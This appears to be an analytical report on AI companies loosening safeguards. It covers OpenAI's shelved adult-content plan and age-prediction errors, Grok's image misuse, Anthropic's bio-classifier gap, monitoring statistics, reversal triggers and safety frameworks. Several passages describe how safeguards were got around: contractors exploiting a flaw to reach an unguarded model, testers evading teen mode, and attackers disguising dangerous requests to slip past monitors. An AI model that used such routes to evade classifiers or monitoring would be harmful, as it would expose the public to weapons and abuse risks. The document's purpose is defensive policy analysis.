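This is an upper estimate. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10%, which would make the figure 10 million. The system may also have improved since the test. Some of the 100 million presumably gave their real age when they signed up, and ChatGPT restricts those users whatever the model predicts.

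The number of minors who had erotic conversations would be smaller still, because most wouldn't ask for them. If one in ten of the 12 million did, 1.2 million would be exposed. But the teenagers who want erotica have the most reason to lie about their age or borrow a parent's account, so the error rate among them could be well above 12%. The system is also likely to misjudge the same accounts every week, in which case the total would stay near 12 million but those teenagers would have access for months.

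The ages of the minors who pass the check also matter. A 17-year-old is probably easier to mistake for an adult than an 11-year-old is, and most people would consider the 17-year-old's exposure less serious. A single error rate for everyone under 18 doesn't show either difference.

Exposure would also depend on how OpenAI used the selfie check. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, but The Next Web describes a plan that relied on age prediction instead of firm identity checks. Suppose a selfie check wrongly passes 5% of minors. If everyone who wanted erotica had to pass both age prediction and the selfie check, and the two checks' errors were independent, about 600,000 of the 12 million could get in. The real figure would probably be higher, because a teenager who behaves like an adult online may also look like one in a selfie. If the selfie were only a way to appeal, as in the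 system OpenAI launched, all 12 million would get in without one, and some of the other 88 million could get in by appealing.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

OpenAI could let fewer minors through by treating more accounts as teenagers' accounts. The table shows how that might affect adults if ChatGPT had 700 million adult users and 100 million under 18. Apart from the 12%, the rates are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the system gives each account a score, that adults' and minors' scores follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the starting threshold misclassifies 5% of adults.

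| Minors classed as adults | Number of minors | Adults classed as minors | Number of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 5% | 35 million |
| 5% | 5 million | 12% | 84 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 31% | About 220 million |

Each step misclassifies more adults per additional minor kept out than the one before. Moving from 12% to 5% keeps out 7 million more minors and misclassifies 49 million more adults, or 7 adults per minor. Moving from 5% to 1% misclassifies about 34 more adults per additional minor kept out.

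An adult misclassified as a minor can verify their age with a selfie, so the harm is usually some lost time and privacy. If errors are weighed by the harm they do, a company should accept many of these to prevent one serious harm to a child. But the restrictions also cover graphic violence and depictions of self-harm, so a stricter threshold would inconvenience many adults who never wanted erotica. OpenAI could avoid this by using a strict threshold for erotica and a looser one for the other restricted content.

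OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Even if that is true, an industry-standard error rate can still be too high for a product that 100 million minors use. To show that it could keep minors out, OpenAI would need to publish how often the system mistakes minors for adults, and adults for minors, at its chosen threshold. It would need to break those rates down by age and measure them on accounts whose owners' ages it had confirmed independently. It would also need to have testers try to pass as adults.

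Tests in 2026 suggest that a minor could easily pass as an adult on ChatGPT. Over a week, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Later they said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute receives some funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it evaluates.

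These tests can't give an error rate, because the testers weren't real teenagers and a real teenager's account would have a longer history. But they reveal a serious gap, since a user's statement that she is 13 should count for more than the time of day she logs on. The testers also found that ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual roleplay, but this protects only the teenagers the system recognises. As long as OpenAI restricts erotica for everyone, teenagers the system misses are protected too.

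### Whether adults would be harmed

OpenAI had the least evidence for its claim about adults. When it briefed its council on wellbeing and AI in January 2026, all eight members objected. They warned that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the age check. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company had already told them it planned to go ahead. OpenAI's staff also worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and erotic chats replacing real relationships.

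The advisers' agreement is a good reason for caution, but it is expert opinion about a product that hadn't launched. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports a counselling firm's survey of 1,012 US adults, in which nearly one in three said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The survey is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the relationships helped or harmed people.

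OpenAI could have run a trial by recruiting adults who wanted access to erotica, confirming their ages, giving the feature to a random half, and comparing the two groups' attachment, sleep, relationships and signs of crisis after several months. If 0.15% of people in the group without the feature showed heightened attachment in a given week, the company would need about 16,000 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial of this size couldn't detect a change in suicides, which are much rarer, so OpenAI would also need a rule for stopping early if signs of crisis increased. It would have to decide how to handle volunteers who had recently been in crisis, because leaving them out would make the feature look safer than it is.

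OpenAI said it was training its models to discourage exclusive emotional dependence and encourage real-life relationships, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. These measures are sensible, and a trial would show whether they still worked in a product designed for intimacy.

### The case for letting adults decide

Even without a trial, there is a strong argument for lifting the ban. Adults can buy erotic novels in ordinary bookshops without proving that reading them is good for their mental health. A story about consenting adults, written for one person to read in private, doesn't expose or deceive anyone else. When a company with hundreds of millions of users forbids such stories, it imposes its own view of decency on all of them. Altman made this point when he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police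 of the world". Fortune (2025) reports that he compared the plan to the way society sets boundaries for R-rated films.

Most of the people the ban restricts would probably come to no harm without it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. Even if the true share were ten times higher, more than 98% of users would show no such signs. The share might rise once OpenAI allowed erotica, but defenders of the ban would still have to justify restricting everyone else to protect a small minority.

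Some people also value their attachments. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users described losing friendships and romantic relationships, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to bring the model back. Adults are usually free to form such attachments, even if others find them worrying or unwise.

A ban also doesn't end the demand. Nolan describes companion services such as Replika and Character.ai, and a highly sexualised character called Ani that xAI added to its chatbot Grok in 2025. If ChatGPT turns adults away, some will go to companies that attract less scrutiny and may handle a crisis worse. The ban could then leave the most vulnerable users less safe, though nobody seems to have measured this.

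The comparison with films is limited because a film can't remember a lonely viewer's secrets or adjust itself to keep that person watching. The businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out, and pointed out that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be, even for young adults. OpenAI also had a financial interest. In August 2025, Altman had said he was proud that the company had resisted temptations like adding a "sex bot avatar", which could have increased growth but conflicted with its long-term goals. Two months later, he announced that the company would allow erotica. The financial interest is a reason to want more than his word that the product is safe, though it doesn't make adults any less entitled to choose.

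The argument from autonomy is most persuasive for written fiction and less so for a chatbot that plays a devoted partner every night. OpenAI could have let verified adults write erotic stories once its age check was good enough, and limited partner roleplay to volunteers in a trial until it had results.

### Why OpenAI shelved the plan

OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, but that month its head of applications, Fidji Simo, said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed it again to work on higher priorities, and later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. According to The Next Web's account of reporting by the Financial Times, OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. This amounted to admitting that it didn't yet have the evidence about adults that the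 October announcement required.

Engineers also had trouble retraining the models. OpenAI had trained them to avoid sexual content, and getting them to produce it reliably was harder than expected. When engineers used sexual material as training data, the models also generated illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. Under the ban, OpenAI had not needed to separate legal sexual content from illegal content.

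Some investors had a different objection, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with relatively little upside. Because business concerns played such a large part, the decision to shelve the plan is weak evidence of how dangerous the plan was. We also can't infer from it what error rate OpenAI would have accepted if the feature had promised more revenue.

In September 2026 the plan still had no release date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI kept using age prediction because it also needs it for its teenage protections. The company can therefore measure and improve the system while the ban limits the damage from errors in age prediction.

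### Grok's image tools

xAI allowed more and dealt with the consequences afterwards. In early 2026, people used Grok to undress pictures of real people, and the resulting images spread widely on X, the social network where the chatbot operates. Grok also generated child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. xAI issued a safety patch, but users could still create sexualised images of people who hadn't consented, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. On that evidence the patch didn't solve the problem, although without before-and-after figures we can't tell how much it reduced it.

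Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* that three teenagers, two of them still minors, sued xAI in March, accusing it of fostering an environment that allowed child sexual abuse material to spread. The court had not yet tested their claims.

An age check would have done little for the people in these pictures, because an adult can use the tool to undress a child or a colleague in a photograph as easily as a teenager can. Asking users to confirm that the person consented wouldn't help much either, since users can lie. The better safeguard is to block sexualised edits of real people altogether. A company should test that block against determined attackers before releasing the tool, because it can't recall the images afterwards.

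OpenAI's plan avoided most of this danger because it would have allowed erotic text but no erotic images, audio or video. A company spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography. Axios reports that what happened with Grok nevertheless alarmed OpenAI's investors. The Grok episode was a good reason to oppose erotic images, but it had little bearing on written stories about fictional adults.

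## Monitoring after the change

xAI found out how people would use Grok's image tools by releasing them and watching. A company that relaxes a safeguard more carefully will still say that it plans to watch for trouble and tighten the rule again if it has to. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the trouble the company can see, and on whether it sees it soon enough to act.

### What a clean record rules out

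After loosening a classifier, a company checks n conversations and finds nothing harmful. If the true share of harmful conversations is p, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can be 95% confident that p lies below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is:

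p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier estimates for bug bounties that turned up no jailbreak relied on it too.

Monitoring seldom catches every harmful conversation. If it detects only a share d of them, the chance that a given conversation is both harmful and detected is p × d, and the limit rises to 3/(n × d). With a million conversations and d = 0.2:

3 / (1,000,000 × 0.2) = 15 per million

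If the company checked a million conversations and found no misuse, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to 15 harmful requests per million, compared with the 10 per million assumed in earlier examples. To rule out a rate above 1 per million, it would have to check 15 million conversations and find no misuse. If it found a single case in the first million, the upper limit would rise to about 24 per million.

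The detection share is the hardest of these numbers to know. A company can estimate it by having testers hold harmful conversations and counting how many the monitoring finds. If it finds 10 out of 50, the best estimate is 20%, but with so few tests the true share could be as low as 11%, which would raise the limit from 15 to about 27 per million. Testers may also be easier to catch than real attackers. Anthropic wrote in its explanation of Fable 5's biology safeguards that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If monitoring detected only 2% of their harmful conversations, finding no harm in a million conversations would rule out only rates above 150 per million.

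### Harms too rare or too slow to count

Counting works well when a harm is common and easy to recognise. If an image generator started allowing pictures of politicians, and 200 in every million pictures broke the remaining rules, staff who checked 100,000 pictures chosen at random would expect to find about 20 violations. If the rate then doubled, they would probably notice after checking another 100,000.

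For biological weapons, the event to count is an attack. A year without one rules out only a rate above three attacks a year, and nobody feared a rate that high. In the earlier pathogen example, the chance of a catastrophe was about 1 in 830 a year. A company would need about 2,500 years without an attack to confirm that the chance was no higher than that. Anthropic gave a similar reason for preferring prevention in its February 2026 risk report, saying that rare catastrophes offer few early warning signs, so a company can't respond to them by trial and error.

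Weapons projects can also take so long that a company reviewing its decision after three months might not yet have seen the result of any project begun since the change.

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but an attack can be over before it is counted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company had disrupted, describes criminals who used Claude to break into businesses. In one case, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A company that counted such attacks weekly would see that they had become more common and might restore the safeguard in time to protect later victims, but it would be too late to protect the victim in that case.

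### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic accidentally ran a large test of missing safeguards from May 2025 to April 2026, when the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models lacked the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

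A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of flagged traffic. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The contractors had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of attacker Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got hired, and that a job testing the models' defences would have been enough.

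Once it knew of the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the users had typed and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Of these, from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| From anyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last row and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

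That is probably right, but the review is weaker evidence than 133 million exchanges might suggest. The number of people matters more than the number of exchanges, since one attacker could account for hundreds of exchanges. If the review had a 20% chance of exposing any given attacker, finding none among 50,000 people is consistent with as many as 15. The review was weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. The testers' job was to ask for dangerous material, so an attacker working as a tester would have looked like the others. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts, though reading them all wouldn't have taken long, and a clean sample of that size could still leave up to 34 concerning transcripts among the rest.

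The episode is poor evidence that the biology classifiers do little. The contractors were doing paid, assigned work, and an attacker looking for an unguarded model had no reason to expect one there. A company that announces it is relaxing its safeguards, by contrast, tells attackers where to find one.

Despite the reassuring review, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had rated this risk very low in February and now says it should have rated it low. The February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. This reasoning is sound because the gap was evidence about how well Anthropic notices gaps, even though it had probably done no harm.

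A simple test could have found the missing classifiers. In February, Anthropic described sending identical sets of test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checking that all three blocked the same content. If the company had also run those prompts through the contractors' platforms, it would have discovered the problem on the first attempt. After changing a safeguard, a company should run a test like this on every route to the model, including those it doesn't sell.

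In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz worried less about the original mistake than about how long such mistakes last and how many people they reach. He wrote that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks one of those models was Mythos Preview, running without classifiers to block biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring. The company contained it within 90 minutes of the tip, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

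### Meta's looser enforcement

Few AI companies have published figures from before and after relaxing a safeguard, so the best comparison comes from social media. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would focus its automated systems mainly on illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. It would generally act on less severe violations only after a user reported them. It also dropped some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender. Meta said it had been removing millions of posts a day, and that one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes.

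Its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 allowed a rough comparison with the quarter before.

| Measure | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement mistakes in the United States | | Down about 50% |
| Bullying and harassment, as a share of views on Facebook | 0.06% to 0.07% | 0.07% to 0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, as a share of views on Facebook | 0.06% to 0.07% | About 0.09% |

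Meta reported that violating content had stayed largely unchanged in most areas. The increases were tiny in absolute terms, but using the midpoint of each range, harassment rose by about 15% and violent content by nearly 40%. That is about 1 million more views of harassment and 2.5 million more views of violent material for every 10 billion views. Whether halving the number of mistakes justifies these increases depends on how much harm wrongful removals and wrongful approvals each do. For most of this material, the two probably do roughly similar harm.

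The measures are open to several objections. A company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement hasn't improved, so the share of removals that were wrong would have been more informative than the number. The figure for mistakes covers one country, while those for harmful content cover Facebook worldwide. Meta also measured harmful content against its new rules, so an insult that the old rules banned and the new ones allow no longer counts.

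An average over all views is also a poor measure of what happens to the people most likely to be targets. If a change doubled the abuse aimed at 1% of users and left everyone else unaffected, the average would barely move. In April 2025 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions, criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, without disclosing what it had done beforehand to study their effects on human rights. The Board called on Meta to assess those effects.

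Even with these faults, Meta's figures are better than anything an AI company has published about relaxing a safeguard. Meta could produce them because posts stay on its platforms, where staff can sample them later. An AI company can do the same only if it keeps its users' conversations.

### Keeping conversations long enough to search them

In May 2025, Anthropic planned offline monitoring of stored conversations. It hoped to find jailbreaks that people were actually using, and possibly to measure how often new ones appeared.

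By February 2026, Anthropic was giving offline monitoring less emphasis. That may have been a fair judgement about catching attackers, but it looks worse for a company about to loosen its safeguards. Once a real-time classifier stops flagging some kind of request, the company can't tell from the classifier's logs how much misuse now gets through, and needs a second check to measure it. Offline monitoring would also be the natural way to raise the detection share in the rule of three.

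Anthropic soon also wanted stored data to detect misuse that a company can miss if it looks at one request at a time. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, records that staff finished an internal report in March 2026 on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models followed in June.

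A 30-day retention period is rather short for biology. An attacker who asked a model 36 questions over six months would have asked roughly six in any 30-day window. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer, but it could assemble the whole series only if its automated systems had flagged the early questions when they arrived.

The rule conflicted with zero data retention, under which an AI company doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally understood why retention helped security, but that many in regulated industries found it hard to use models that required it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the company as backing away from the rule under pressure from these customers. OpenAI had announced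 its own approach in August, a system called Private Safety Processing, meant to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts and outputs.

Anthropic's solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a business store the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or evidence that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. Alerts go to the customer's staff for review, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the conversations. More than 100 businesses helped design the system, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026.

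This arrangement seems good for a bank worried about a rogue employee. It works less well if the customer itself is the attacker, because the alerts go to the people misusing the model. It could also make it harder to trace a campaign across several organisations, because each one's data is stored separately. The announcement doesn't say how Anthropic would link the data, or whether customers must report what they find. Without those reports, Anthropic couldn't calculate how misuse had changed after a relaxation. It could reduce this problem by asking customers for monthly counts of confirmed cases, which would not reveal what anyone had typed.

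The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic let more security work through for eligible customers at about the same time as it gave up the ability to search their past conversations. Fable 5.1 launched in September with looser cyber safeguards than Fable 5, and these customers could use both models with nothing stored until the new system was ready. The real-time classifiers kept running, and a large bank is an unlikely attacker. But criminals steal enterprise credentials, and Anthropic had said it needed the data partly because such thefts are hard to spot.

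Stored conversations are useful only if someone investigates them. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

### What the September 2026 threat report revealed

Most of what the public knows about detected misuse comes from companies' occasional reports. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biology. Anthropic says it was the first report from any company to share evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). Until then, a count of such public cases would have been zero, partly because of what companies had chosen to disclose.

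*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one of the biological cases, in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for Claude to help write a research funding application. The proposed work would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to change how well it spreads and evades the immune system. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, as calling its findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

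The case shows why biological misuse is hard to count. Scientists with no interest in weapons also apply for grants to study how viruses spread, and their requests for help with the paperwork look much the same as an attacker's. To decide whether this was an attack, Anthropic had to judge who was asking and why. A classifier given only the text can't do that reliably, and a looser one might have let the request through as ordinary academic writing.

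Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. They are good evidence that capable people try to misuse its models, but they don't show how often this happens, so a reader can't tell from them whether misuse rose or fell after a particular change.

None of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of distillation, in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another. This is consistent with Fable 5's safeguards still working after Anthropic relaxed them, but the result would look much the same if attackers had not yet tried Fable 5. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the period, and at most three and a half of those weeks came after Anthropic loosened the model's biology classifier on 7 August. Attackers may also have preferred Opus and Sonnet models because those had fewer restrictions.

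### A plan fixed in advance

To learn more from a relaxation than these examples allow, a company needs a baseline from before the change. It should measure misuse for several weeks under the old safeguard and keep measuring it the same way afterwards. The simplest way is to leave the old classifier running after the new one takes over, without letting it block requests. Otherwise the measure changes along with the safeguard, and the count of flagged requests will fall even if misuse has risen.

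A baseline for wrongful enforcement is also useful. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and granted about 1,700 of them, or 3.3%. If a looser classifier is more precise, the company should overturn fewer bans, though this figure leaves out wrongly banned users who never appeal.

The company also needs a comparison group that keeps the old safeguard, since misuse can rise for unrelated reasons, such as the release of a new hacking tool. If confirmed cases went up by 50% among users with the looser setting and by 40% among the rest, the relaxation would explain only a small part of the increase. However, attackers may move to accounts with the looser setting, and the comparison would then overstate how much new misuse the change caused.

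A reversal trigger is a result, specified before the relaxation, that would cause the company to restore the safeguard. Anthropic came close to having one for biology. In 2025 it estimated that a public universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten, and said that if such jailbreaks turned out to be far more common, it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations as needed". This wasn't a trigger, because Anthropic committed only to considering action. It could easily have turned the estimate into one, for instance by undertaking to restore its strictest classifier whenever such a jailbreak was available on more than 18 days in any 90.

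The signals and triggers should differ by domain. The ones below are illustrative.

| Domain | Signals | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Time that testers need to get past the safeguards; catch rate on a fixed set of requests; test prompts on every route | Testers succeed in half the time they used to need, or any route stops blocking | Restore the old classifier the same day and investigate afterwards |
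| Cyberattack | Confirmed misuse each week; reports from victims; stolen access keys | 30 confirmed cases in a week, against a usual 20 | Restore the block for new and unverified accounts |
| Sexual content | Complaints from people depicted; random samples of output | Any confirmed sexual image of a child, or twice the usual complaints | Suspend the image tool but leave written fiction alone |
| Self-harm | Clinicians' ratings of sampled answers; missed referrals to crisis services | Substandard answers rise by a fifth | Return to the previous model for these conversations |

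In biology, the signals measure the state of the defences, because a trigger that waited for an attack would come too late. Repeated testing used to be slow, but Anthropic has built an automated attacker that can do much of it. On eight bounty questions and three generations of biology classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. A company with a similar tool could test a loosened classifier every week and compare the results with those from before the change.

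The cybersecurity trigger has to allow for chance. If a company normally confirms 20 cases a week, it will see 30 or more, enough to set off the trigger, in about 2% of weeks even when misuse hasn't changed. Over 12 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly one in four. If misuse doubled, the trigger would go off in the first week about 95% of the time, but if misuse rose by a quarter, it would go off in only 18% of weeks. To catch smaller increases, the company could add up cases over a month, but it would then detect any increase later. That delay is acceptable for most phishing but not for attacks on hospitals.

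The value of a reversal trigger also depends on the company's ability to act on it. The harm before a reversal depends on how long the company takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and restore the safeguard. If a relaxation leads to 10 extra harmful answers a day, and these steps take 14, 5 and 2 days, users will receive 210 such answers before the safeguard is restored. Halving the restoration time would prevent 10 of them, and halving the time to notice the problem would prevent 70. Anthropic's 90-minute response to the stolen access key was impressive, but it made little difference to an exposure that had already lasted for weeks.

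The decision to restore the safeguard can be the slowest step, because customers will have built products on the looser setting and will object to losing it. A company can speed up the decision by announcing the triggers for restoring the safeguard along with the relaxation, and by keeping the old classifier ready to run. It should also rehearse the switch back at least once, since a classifier unused for six months may no longer work with the current model.

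## Written rules and who decides

A company can write down in advance what would justify loosening a safeguard and what would make it restore one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has defined with much precision what would justify loosening. Their published safety frameworks describe in detail how they will add protection as models become more dangerous, but include only a few sentences of rules on reducing it.

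### What the frameworks require

The closest thing Anthropic has to a test for removing safeguards is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, last revised in July 2026. Anthropic promises to keep safeguards as its risk reports describe them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. Under the policy, Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes "do not significantly increase the level of risk".

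The aim is sensible, but Anthropic doesn't define a significant increase or commit to gathering particular evidence before a change. The clause also exempts temporary changes without limiting how long they can last, even though a month without a safeguard can do permanent harm.

Disclosure can also come late. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. If it loosened a classifier the day after one cut-off, it might not have to report the change for about seven months. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when it loosens the safeguards on an existing one. The policy therefore didn't require a separate analysis of the August 2026 biology update.

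Anthropic's promise about known biological and chemical weapons is firmer, since it commits the company to "equally or more robust measures over time". This resembles a non-inferiority test, but the baseline is unclear. If the baseline is the policy's minimum, the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic could give up much of the extra protection it added for Fable 5. If the baseline is the classifier being replaced, any loss of robustness would break the promise. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decides how to interpret it.

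OpenAI uses the same standard for adding and removing safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI may drop one if the others are enough. For each safeguard, it also chooses a way to measure effectiveness and sets "an efficacy threshold". These thresholds could be a good test for relaxing safeguards, because a loosened classifier would still have to meet its threshold. But OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing the thresholds, and it could lower one when it loosens the classifier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, raises the concern that OpenAI hadn't discussed what level of assurance would suffice.

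After loosening a safeguard, OpenAI repeats its review only if the existing safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples of changes that call for a new review include releasing a model's weights and adding major features. Removing a classifier that the report relied on would seem to call for one too, though a small change to the classifier's threshold might not. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

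Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a web page summarising the company's rules, lists steps for detecting when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and for having mitigations ready when it does. None of these steps concerns withdrawing a mitigation later. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 revision tightened one requirement by adding security measures against insiders and well-resourced groups, but it criticises the new section on governance as thin.

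These frameworks also don't cover many of the decisions companies face. OpenAI's plan to allow erotica didn't threaten thousands of deaths, so the Preparedness Framework had no test for the company to apply before lifting the ban. Anthropic deals with harms short of catastrophe mainly through its Usage Policy.

At both companies, the chief executive has a large say in the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

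Outsiders can find it hard to tell who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Rewriting a framework or retuning a classifier

Companies scrutinise a change to a framework differently from a change to one classifier. The table includes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document in which the company explains how it meets its legal obligations.

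| Document | Changing the document | Loosening one safeguard it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board approves the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; Anthropic publishes it by the day it takes effect | No separate procedure; Anthropic reports noteworthy changes, generally in a later risk report |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | The same process, if the old safeguards report no longer reasonably applies |
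| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Legal staff oversee the change; a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish company see material changes; OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days | OpenAI updates its report on the model if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk |

In May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic loosened its written requirement for which thieves those protections had to stop. The requirement already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic said the biological threat depended on many people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft.

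The timing fits Mowshowitz's worry that companies rewrite their rules when those rules are about to apply. But Anthropic published its reason, so outsiders could dispute it, for example by pointing out that a single stolen copy posted online would also give many people access.

An earlier change is harder to defend. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That may be true, but Anthropic had just missed a deadline and had an obvious interest in allowing itself more time. Under its current policy, Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them.

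Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers in response to how people use its models, so a board couldn't sensibly approve every change. Publishing the details of each change could also help attackers find newly opened gaps. The size of a change's effect would be a better basis for deciding who must approve it. Staff could log small adjustments and send a change to senior management once the total increase in misses, compared with the original classifier, exceeded a fixed margin.

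OpenAI's security rules require staff to authorise, document, test and approve changes to systems before they take effect, and to keep a way to reverse them. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. A company could apply the same procedure to changes to the classifiers that guard against weapons.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore make the change before explaining it, and the law sets no standard of evidence for the explanation.

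The duty to explain a change also depends on how specific the framework was. A company that promised to maintain a particular classifier with a stated catch rate may have to change its framework to weaken that classifier, while a company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" can weaken the same classifier without changing its framework. The law may therefore give cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

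Legal frameworks can cover more than voluntary ones. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, covers cyberattacks, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the level of severe harm in its Preparedness Framework.

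The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with changes to a particular model. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's remaining risks are acceptable. OpenAI says it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined".

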